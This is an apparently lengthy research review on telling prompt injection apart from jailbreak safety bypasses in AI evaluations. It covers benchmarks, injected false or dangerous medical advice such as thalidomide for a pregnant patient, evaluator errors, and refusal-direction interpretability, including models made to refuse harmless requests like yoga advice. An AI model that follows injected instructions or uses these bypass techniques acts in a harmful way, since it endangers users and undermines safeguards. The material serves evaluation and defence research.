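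In one banking task, the user asks for a recurring payment of the amount they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50. The incorrect target schedules the payment for the following day, and the harmful target schedules a payment of 51. We would expect a banking assistant to set up a payment of 51 without objection if the customer asked for it, so the change is harmful only because the customer didn't ask for it. Another harmful target deletes a code repository that the user wanted to mark as a favourite, although people often delete their own repositories. A third turns off a security check in some code, which a developer might ask for while testing.

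To find out whether these attacks bypassed safety training, someone would have to ask each model plainly for the harmful target and see whether it refused. Gong and colleagues didn't run that comparison. Their run without an injection shows that the model doesn't schedule 51 when the user wants 50, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse to schedule 51 for a user who wanted that.

All seven models had lower success rates for harmful targets than for incorrect ones, and safety training may have contributed to the gap. Claude Opus 5 is the most suggestive case, with 4.1% for harmful targets and 19.2% for incorrect ones. However, harmful targets had lower success rates than fixed targets in only five of the 70 combinations of model and language dataset, all involving Claude.

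But the two tracks used different targets. A harmful target needed a material consequence, whereas an incorrect one could be any substantive error, and small errors may be easier to induce. In agent tasks where the correct next step was only to look something up, a harmful target had to be an action that changed something, while an incorrect target could just be an altered lookup.

The harmful targets seem to have been further from the correct answer than the incorrect targets were. The researchers used a language model to compare how likely each target was with how likely the correct answer was. Across three groups of tasks, the median gap was 53% to 74% smaller for incorrect targets than for fixed ones, but only 45% to 61% smaller for harmful targets. If closeness helps an attack, this difference alone would lower the success rate on the harmful track, even in a model with no safety training.

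Some of the targets were also mislabelled. Three experts reviewed samples and confirmed the labels on 86.7% of the targets labelled harmful language and 91.3% of those labelled incorrect. A cleaner test would pair targets that are equally close to the right answer and differ only in whether the model refuses them when asked directly.

### False statements planted in skills

*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 planted instructions from the skills benchmark and classes ten of them as content manipulation. These include adding a claim that the Earth is flat, removing political content, promoting natural remedies and casting doubt on climate science. The label is a little loose, since one of the ten cancels calendar events, which is an action. Safety training might make a model somewhat resistant to several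 others, depending on what its developer has taught it about medical or political misinformation.

With no added defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the planted action in 36.0% of 139 test cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 52.5% and Nemotron-3-Super in 12.2%. These figures pool all 48 instructions, including those to steal data or delete files. Fujinuma and colleagues don't give a separate rate for content manipulation, so we can't tell whether agents are more likely to write a falsehood than to leak a file.

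The researchers tested a defence called a guardian, a second language model that reads each skill and passes a rewritten version to the agent. For Sonnet 4.5, a guardian that answered the agent's questions as it worked cut the rate to 12.9%, and one that rewrote every skill beforehand cut it to 7.2%. A warning in the system prompt that named the exact attack reduced it only to 23.0%.

Both guardians removed the flat-earth claim from a skill for editing Word documents, and the finished document didn't contain it. In another case, the guardian that worked beforehand kept an instruction to give everyone full access to a spreadsheet. It reformatted the instruction as a numbered step, and the agent carried it out.

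The guardians seem to have dropped text that was out of place rather than text they judged harmful. They were instructed to produce accurate and helpful documentation, not to look for attacks, and Fujinuma and colleagues describe the removal of injections as a by-product of summarising. A remark about the shape of the Earth doesn't belong in a guide to editing documents, but one about file permissions might. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the instructions that survived advance rewriting generally read like normal operating guidance. A false delivery date in a skill about deliveries might well have survived too.

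Fujinuma and colleagues also found that an injection's success depends heavily on how it is presented. In 43 test cases, chosen because the agent was particularly vulnerable, adding reworded versions of the same instructions raised the success rate from 55.8% to 81.4%. Some of that increase comes from having more attempts, but the result is another reason not to attribute the whole difference in NTBench to the choice of target.

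### When a false answer is dangerous

A manipulated answer can be far more dangerous than a wrong start time. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). They wrote 12 clinical scenarios and ran each one three times per model with an injection and three times without.

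Some injections promoted red ginseng or an opioid in a way that fitted the patient's complaint. Others presented invented research in favour of a dangerous treatment. The model's main recommendation was unsafe in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection and in 4 of 108 without one. Two turns later, 75 of the 108 injected conversations still contained the manipulated advice.

In the most serious scenario, the injection tried to make models recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it in all six of their injected conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku in none of its three. In October 2025, the researchers repeated this scenario with larger models and a refined attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. None of these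 three models recommended it in the control runs.

Lee and colleagues also report success rates by level of harm, but the counts behind them don't match their list of scenarios. Five extremely harmful scenarios, each run three times on each of three models, should give 45 conversations, but they report 36. The overall totals do match the list.

Li and Zhao's point about missing information holds up much better in this study. The injected text was in the patient's own message. In the later experiment, the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that alters the message before it reaches the model. The whole message then arrives under the user label, so no label separates the patient's words from the injected ones. A better grasp of the instruction hierarchy wouldn't help with that, though a model could still detect that the advice is medically wrong.

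The thalidomide recommendations are dangerous, but they may not be safety bypasses. Lee and colleagues describe the attacks as overcoming the models' safety mechanisms, and they say Claude 3 Haiku refused in this scenario. However, a model can decline to recommend thalidomide either because it was trained to refuse such requests or because it has learned that the drug is wrong for the patient. Invented research could lead the model to treat the drug as sound medicine and recommend it, without weakening any trained refusal.

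The models didn't recommend thalidomide in the control conversations, where nobody interfered, but we can't tell from those conversations what they would do if someone openly asked them to recommend a drug known to harm the baby. If they refused that request but recommended the drug under the injection, that would be evidence of a safety bypass. The injection produced advice that could seriously harm a child, but without that comparison we don't know whether it had to get past a refusal.

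## Which tests of behaviour tell the two effects apart?

Neither NTBench nor the thalidomide study measured how often the model complies when someone asks for the same thing directly (a *plain-request baseline*). Without this baseline, an attack success rate is hard to interpret.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One model, Vicuna, complied with 24% of the requests without a jailbreak. Three of the jailbreaks had success rates of 32% to 34% on Vicuna, so they added only 8 to 10 percentage points. Another model, Llama 2, complied with none of the requests without a jailbreak, so there is no baseline to subtract from an attack's success rate on that model.

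The refusals in the baseline also have to come from the model. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), which put 50 high-risk cybersecurity requests directly to eight models, warns that a refusal rate can combine refusals by the model with requests the company blocked before the model could answer. If a company's filter stopped the plain request, the baseline doesn't show whether safety training would have made the model refuse it.

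### Refusals that come and go

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times, unchanged. Their automated scorer found at least one successful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found one for about 42%.

If each attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

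$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

If $p$ is 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. An attack that gets 25 attempts at each request therefore needs to be compared with 25 attempts without the attack, or successes due to the extra attempts will be credited to the attack.

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested whether two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, still refused requests after the wording changed. For each model, Heverin took about 65 requests it had initially refused, reworded each one 25 times, and sorted the 3,274 answers by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the reworded requests and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But for 27.7% of GPT-4o's original requests and 31.8% of GPT-4.1's, at least one of the 25 rewordings produced at least some of the forbidden material.

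These failures were concentrated in certain requests. If every reworded request had been equally likely to succeed, around 70% of the original requests would have succeeded in at least one rewording. Requests for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, succeeded in 16.0% of attempts on GPT-4o and 24.0% on GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never did. Heverin also counted partial compliance, in which the model refused but still gave useful information. This made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 1.7% of GPT-4.1's, and a search for refusal phrases would have missed it.

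Heverin didn't repeat the original wording 25 times as a comparison, so we can't tell how much of the instability came from the rewording rather than chance. Some of the reworded requests also asked for only a high-level or non-operational description. A developer might be happy for a model to answer those, and such answers wouldn't then be failed refusals. The study does show that a single refusal to a request is a poor baseline.

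### The same request in a different setting

The baseline has to be measured in the setting where the attack takes place. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests as ordinary conversation and as tasks to carry out with tools, with no attack in either setting. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models had tools and were told to use them. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation and 9.6% with tools. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models, even when the instructions asked for a conversational reply.

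A tester might measure how often Llama-3.1-8B refuses requests in a chat window, then plant the same requests in web pages for an agent that runs on the model. If the agent complies 90% of the time, but would have complied about as often if its user had asked, the result is easy to mistake for a serious safety bypass. The exact gap between chat and agent compliance is a little uncertain because a language model judged the chat replies, whereas a program checked the agent's output for the relevant tool calls.

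### Removing the attack

A test of an injection also needs a run of the same task without the injection, as NTBench had.

Shaw (2026) found in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* that a test can greatly overstate how often attacks succeed if nobody checks what happened in each run. The benchmark Shaw audited counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, but the user's own task often required that tool too. When Shaw checked what agents had done with the tool in 258 recorded runs, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. Attack-free runs would have exposed the mistake, because the benchmark would have counted successful attacks in runs that contained none.

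The benchmark had also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 injections. One open model's previously reported attack success rate was 62.8%, but the rate fell to 0% after Shaw repaired the test. The model then reached the injected text in 41 of the 43 attacks and never followed it. Testers therefore need to confirm that the model received the injection before they count the result as a success or a failure.

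A model may also ignore an injected instruction that it couldn't have carried out. In one test from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), no injection succeeded against an agent doing office tasks. However, the agent could achieve only three of the six injected goals even when the tester asked for them directly, so the failed injections for the other three aren't evidence of resistance.

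### Matching the objectives and changing the channel

To separate redirection from a safety bypass, testers need some injected objectives that the model carries out when asked plainly and some that it refuses. The objectives should otherwise be as similar as possible, because an injection's success depends heavily on its objective. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compares six kinds of target on the same 37 cases, and average success rates ranged from 9.4% to 21.8%. If the permitted and refused objectives also differ in kind, that difference alone could produce a gap of this size.

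*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a partial solution in which agents received two requests containing the same web address, one to summarise the page and one to use it for something harmful. This keeps the source material the same, but a summary may be easier to produce.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to a matched pair in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They rewrote school maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, then rewrote them again to be about unicorns and potions, keeping the arithmetic and the answer the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the harmful-sounding versions, and they kept only problems whose harmless versions it could solve. They used the pairs to study jailbreaks, but the same design would suit injections.

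Testers should also deliver each objective both in the user's message and in a tool's output, such as a web page. If the model refuses the objective from the user but carries it out when it appears in a web page, placing it there may have helped the attack. To confirm this, testers also need to put the attack's exact text in the user's message. If the text works equally well there, it is a jailbreak delivered through an injection.

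Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rely on success rates that aren't comparable. Comparisons between injections and jailbreaks are especially prone to this problem because the attacks often differ in objective, channel and number of attempts at once.

### A worked example with invented numbers

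The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that testers have 100 permitted objectives and 100 matched objectives that a model normally refuses. When they ask plainly for the normally refused objectives, the model complies with 2 of the 100. They then test two injections, with these results:

| | Permitted objectives followed | Refused objectives with no refusal | Refused objectives with real harmful content |
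|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Not part of the example | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Injection A | 60 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Injection B | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Injection A redirects the model in 60% of the permitted cases. For the refused objectives, its success rate is the same as the baseline:

$$2\% - 2\% = 0 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The tests show that A can manipulate content or hijack actions, depending on which objectives were permitted. They don't show a safety bypass, although a sample of 100 could miss an increase of a few percentage points. A could still be very dangerous if the permitted objectives include sending private files.

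Injection B redirects the model just as often, but it also avoids a refusal in 45% of the normally refused cases. Only 20 of those 45 answers contain what the attacker asked for, which is 44% of them. The success rate for a safety bypass is therefore 20 out of 100, and the increase over the baseline is

$$20\% - 2\% = 18 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Counting missing refusals would have given an increase of 43 points. B has shown both redirection and a safety bypass, but the bypass accounts for less than half of that increase.

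If the two sets of objectives match closely, we can estimate where B fails. Assume that it redirects the model equally often in both sets, so that the model takes up 60 of the 100 refused objectives. It then avoids a refusal in 45 of those 60 cases, or 75%, and gets real content in 20 of the 45:

$$0.60 \times 0.75 \times 0.44 \approx 0.20.$$

The assumption matters, because a model might spot an injection more easily when it asks for something harmful.

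To find out whether B depends on the tool channel, the testers would still have to put the same text in the user's message. If it produced harmful content in about 20 of 100 cases there too, the channel would have added little. If it did so in only 2, the injection would have got past refusals that held when the user sent the same text.

### Why a missing refusal is not enough

Many early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were too vague or incoherent to help the attacker, even though the model hadn't refused.

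Their alternative, StrongREJECT, uses a language model to judge whether an answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The score is

$$(1 - r) \times \frac{s + c}{2},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Specificity, $s$, and convincingness, $c$, begin as ratings from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating for both qualities. An answer rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.75.

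Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases overestimated jailbreak success by an average of 0.484, compared with 0.012 for StrongREJECT. The phrase search's ranking of jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated higher tended to be those that people rated lower.

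Jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety fine-tuning, using harmful requests, and on GPT-4o, using ordinary exam questions. Neither test gave the model a reason to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at suppressing refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers.

The same problem appears in the results of Nguyen, Menon and colleagues. Attacks that translated requests into less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time according to a model that scored the answers using StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because Vicuna treated it as a translation exercise. They hadn't checked their automated scorer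 against human labels, so the 2.7% is approximate, but the answers they read leave little doubt that the 96.0% is too high.

### The jailbreak tax

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, and few people can check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. In some experiments, they used a system prompt or extra training to make a model refuse maths or biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used maths problems that sounded harmful enough for its existing safety training to make it refuse.

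They then measured the *jailbreak tax*, the share of a model's normal accuracy that an attack destroys:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}.$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before the researchers taught it to refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy under attack, counting only the questions it answered. Leaving out the refusals keeps the tax separate from how often the attack gets an answer.

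The largest tax was 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of grade-school maths problems. In one experiment the tax was 91%, so under attack the model would have solved only about 8% of the problems it answered. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, which means that getting past a refusal doesn't have to damage the answer. An attack's success at getting answers was not clearly related to its tax.

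In the Llama experiment, the refusals came from a system prompt, which counts here as an external safeguard, so the Claude results are better evidence about safety training. Two jailbreaks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku in more than 99% of cases, and accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger Llama models lost less performance when jailbroken, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average loss fell from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. So when a strong model doesn't refuse, its answer is more likely to be useful. Testers still have to check it, because a strong model can also misread a request or reply with something harmless.

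### Errors in the scoring

Scoring thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so most studies leave it to an automated evaluator. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six of them against two sets of answers that people had already labelled:

- JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four models under five attacks, including refusals. Three people labelled each answer as failed, partially successful or successful. Mu counted partial successes as successes.
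- JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. It leaves out refusals, and people judged only 73 of the answers to be successful.

Five of the evaluators need a general-purpose language model as a judge, and Mu used the same model for all five. HarmBench has its own trained classifier. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets. Its verdicts matched human judgements on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

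The *false-positive rate* is the share of failed attacks that an evaluator counts as successful. For JADES it was 5.8% on JailbreakQR and 3.9% on JailMeter-Eva. JailbreakBench, which asks the judge for a single overall verdict, did much worse. Its verdicts matched human judgements on 85.5% of JailMeter-Eva, but labelling every attack a failure would have matched them on 78%. People judged only 64.7% of the attacks it labelled successful to have succeeded.

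Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench reported 85 successes, 30 of them false, and missed another 18 real ones. Its overall success rate would have been 26%, close to the true 22%, because many of the errors cancelled out. An evaluator can therefore get the total roughly right while misjudging many individual answers, which matters when researchers want to know which requests got past a refusal.

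False positives matter most when real successes are rare. In the invented example, injection A failed on 98 of the normally refused objectives. A false-positive rate of 5.8% would add five or six false successes to its two real ones, so A would appear to succeed almost 8% of the time. Using the same evaluator for the plain-request baseline removes some of this error, but perhaps not all of it, because a plain refusal is easier to recognise than a rambling answer that only looks helpful, which an attack may produce.

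Both sets of answers are in English, and human labels contain mistakes too. The researchers who developed JADES also built JailbreakQR, which might have given JADES an advantage on that set. But JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which the developers of a rival evaluator built.

### Comparing injections and jailbreaks directly

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, gave small open models 94 injection prompts and 73 jailbreak prompts. They tested ten models on the injections and six on the jailbreaks. These are the results for the five models that completed answers in both tests:

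| Model | Injection prompts that succeeded | Jailbreak prompts that succeeded | Jailbreak prompts that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 of 94 | 49 of 73 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 of 94 | 36 of 73 | 20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67 of 94 | 8 of 73 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 of 94 | 7 of 73 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32 of 94 | 1 of 73 | 18 |

Llama 3.2 3B resisted every injection, but half the jailbreaks worked on it. Qwen3 1.7B showed almost the reverse pattern. At first sight, this is strong evidence that the two weaknesses are separate.

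However, the injection set included jailbreaks based on role-play, and Jaiswal and colleagues judged both sets by whether the model produced restricted material. The tests therefore didn't separate a model obeying someone without authority from an attack getting past a refusal. The prompts in the two sets also had different objectives, and the researchers didn't test those objectives as plain requests, so a model that "failed" might have complied without an attack.

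Missing answers are another problem. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 52 of the 73 jailbreak prompts, and counting only those raises its failure rate from 49% to 69%. In the injection test, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B had no recorded failures, but they often returned nothing. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the empty answers to a safety mechanism that probably acts before the model writes anything. A software fault could also produce empty answers, so the zeros may not reflect safety training.

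### Why didn't the model comply?

Even a model that works properly and received the injection can leave a harmful instruction undone because it detected the harm, detected the injection, or ignored the instruction while doing the user's task. Only detecting the harm would be evidence that safety training worked.

Explicit refusals are rare in some tests of agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on tasks such as debugging and deploying software, with injections that tried to steal credentials or install backdoors, among other things. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, but no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of its runs. In most runs, the agent neither carried out the attack nor explicitly refused.

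The office agent that resisted every injection read an instruction in a calendar entry to forward a security code, then told the user about their appointments without mentioning the instruction. But when the same model had to take actions for the user with no defences in place, attacks succeeded 19% of the time in banking tasks and 58% of the time in messaging tasks. Its silence in the calendar task therefore doesn't show that it could generally recognise injections.

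*VPI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, sorts cases like these with a language model that reads the agent's log. The model labels a case "recognized" if the log contains any sign that the agent understood the injected text to be malicious or inappropriate, and "unrecognized" otherwise. This separates explicit warnings from silence, but an agent might recognise an attack without mentioning it. The "recognized" label also doesn't distinguish an agent that objected to the harm from one that objected to following instructions from a web page.

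Testing an injection with matched permitted and refused objectives can narrow down the explanation for its results. Injection A got the model to follow 60 permitted objectives but only 2 that it normally refuses, so the model can't have been ignoring injections in general. Its response depended on what the injection asked for, which suggests that its refusals were still working. If the model follows neither kind of objective, we learn nothing about its refusals, because it may never have considered the harmful request.

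Testers can also have the user tell the model to follow the steps in the document. The document's instructions then have the user's authority, so the model has less reason to reject them as an injection. If the model carries out the permitted steps but declines the harmful ones, it most likely declined them because it recognised the harm. If it skips the permitted steps too, it may just be bad at following instructions in documents.

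## What changes inside a model when its safety training is bypassed?

When a jailbreak works, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway. Researchers can investigate this in open models because they can record and edit the internal activity that leads to each answer.

### How to find a direction

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. The list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a property such as "this request is harmful" may correspond to a direction in that space.

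The usual way to find a direction is to compare averages. Researchers run harmful prompts through the model and average the lists at one layer and one token position. They do the same with harmless prompts, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and *normalise* the result, which means scaling it to a length of 1:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

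Here each $\mu$ is an average, and the double bars mean length.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model had only two numbers per token. Harmful prompts average (5, 6) and harmless ones average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so

$$v = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

To measure how strongly a prompt activates this direction, we multiply each of the prompt's numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results. The sum is the prompt's *projection* onto the direction. The harmful average has a projection of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 6 = 7.8$, and the harmless average has a projection of 2.8. A new prompt at (7, 1) has a projection of 5.0, roughly halfway between them.

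Researchers can also edit the activity. To remove the direction from the new prompt, they subtract $5.0 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which leaves (4, −3). The projection is now 0, and the part of the activity at right angles to the direction is unchanged. To add the direction to a typical harmless prompt, they add the original difference, (3, 4), which moves the activity from (2, 2) to (5, 6).

A difference between averages doesn't establish a cause, because the harmful prompts might also be shorter or contain more commands, and the calculation would pick up those differences too. To find out whether a direction affects refusal, researchers have to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

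### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens that the chat format places between the instruction and the answer. This produced one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of prompts.

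The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, refusals fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

This is evidence that the direction helps cause refusals, rather than merely accompanying them, because the prompts stayed the same and only the internal activity changed. Most of the models' scores on knowledge and maths tests barely changed, so the edit didn't work by damaging the models in general.

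Removing the direction didn't always make a model comply. In a separate test, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the prompts didn't fully explain the gap between the two model families. Llama 2 evidently had some other way to avoid harmful answers, at least when its system prompt included safety guidelines.

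The researchers also looked at one jailbreak that adds a string of characters to the end of a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, activity along the refusal direction stayed high when they added a random string of the same length, but the jailbreak string cut it to about the level of a harmless request. The model components that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the jailbreak string. The researchers tested only one such string in one small model and called the analysis preliminary.

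Arditi and colleagues warned that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might actually represent "harm" or "danger".

### Detecting harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models represent harm and refusal as separate directions. They had noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the chat format's closing tokens are missing after the instruction, so they measured activity at both the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt.

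At the end of the instruction, the model's internal activity seemed to track whether the request was harmful, while at the end of the prompt it seemed to track whether the model would refuse. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activity at the end of the instruction resembled its activity for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, it resembled its activity for other accepted requests, most of which were harmless. When the model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activity resembled that for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and that for other refused requests by the end of the prompt.

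Zhao and colleagues calculated a direction at each position. They report that in Llama 2 the *cosine similarity* between the two was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things.

Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which harm and refusal would lead to different answers. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

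The harmfulness result is convincing, but the refusal result is harder to interpret, because a direction that simply promotes negative words would keep the answer at "No" however the model assessed harm. A request about making a bomb is more informative. Adding the refusal direction there changed the correct "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what a danger signal should do. A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, because a real refusal would mean declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making refusal words more likely.

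In tests of jailbreaks, the model's internal refusal signal was weak overall, but its harmfulness signal stayed strong for some of them. The researchers built a detector that reads the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

These jailbreak results are correlations. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, added interventions. They paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic, in the same grammatical form and asking for the same kind of output. They then compared the internal difference between the two requests in a roleplay with the difference when both were asked plainly:

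$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Here $r$ is the average difference between harmful and benign requests when asked plainly, and $\delta$ is the same difference inside the roleplay. A score near 1 means the difference along $r$ is about as strong inside the roleplay as outside it, and a score near 0 means little of it remains.

When roleplay overturned a refusal, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened at the tokens that introduce the model's answer. Refusals returned when Chowdhury and colleagues reversed selected changes at those tokens, which is good evidence that the changes helped cause the model to comply. The results come from three model families and four roleplay templates. A part of a template that did little alone could have a large effect when combined with other parts, so no single part explains why the jailbreaks worked.

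### Three kinds of jailbreak

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three families of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They calculated the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using Zhao and colleagues' two positions. In Llama, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers, so the main comparison used layer 27.

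They also calculated two directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. The harmfulness direction was the average for harmful answers minus the average for benign ones, and the refusal direction was the average for refusals minus the average for harmful answers. This let them check whether signals missing from the prompt appeared once the model started writing.

The results for successful jailbreaks on Llama were:

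| Type of prompt | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Both strong |
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Semantic rewriting | Suppressed, below zero | Active | Both strong |
| Code obfuscation | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive | Both inactive |

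Persona framing fits the findings of Zhao and Chowdhury. The model detects a harmful request, but the signal doesn't lead to a refusal.

With code obfuscation, the prompt resembles a harmless one on both measures. An injection that changes only a workshop's start time might look the same, because it contains nothing harmful. Low refusal activity therefore isn't enough to identify a safety bypass. Researchers also need to know that the same request activates the refusal direction when someone asks plainly.

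With semantic rewriting, the model complied even though the refusal direction was active. This doesn't fit a simple account in which jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal. Chua and colleagues list suppressed refusal as a general feature of successful attacks, but their results for rewriting contradict this. The refusal signal may have been too weak to change the answer, or refusal may also depend on activity that this direction doesn't capture.

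The measurement could also be misleading because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the directions may partly reflect differences in style. Rewriting suppressed the harmfulness signal most strongly in the first few and last few layers. Chua and colleagues suggest that rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions. The suppression in the early layers could also come from the wording itself, since the model has done little processing of the request's meaning by that point.

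The patterns were less distinct in Qwen. Persona framing and semantic rewriting both left moderate to high activity along both directions, although a layer-by-layer analysis found that rewriting pushed activity along the harmfulness direction below zero in Qwen as well. Code-obfuscated prompts again resembled harmless ones. Chua and colleagues also found related directions in Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma, but harmfulness and refusal separated more clearly within the prompt in some model families than in others.

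With persona framing and semantic rewriting, both signals became strong again during the answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, but too late to stop. This is plausible, but they calculated the harmfulness direction from the difference between harmful and benign answers, so most harmful answers should score highly on it. They also measured each prompt type at the token where its signal peaked, which could exaggerate the recovery. A strong signal shows that the model's activity differs when it writes harmful text, but not that the model could use that difference to stop.

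### Linking harmfulness to refusal

Chua and colleagues then tried to make the two signals work together. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, trains a model to activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. For a harmful prompt, the penalty during training is

$$L_h = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the model's activity lines up with each direction, and $m$ is the level that both should reach. The penalty disappears only when both signals are strong enough. A similar penalty applies while the model writes its answer, in case it detects the harm only then.

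The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen:

| Type of attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic rewriting | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
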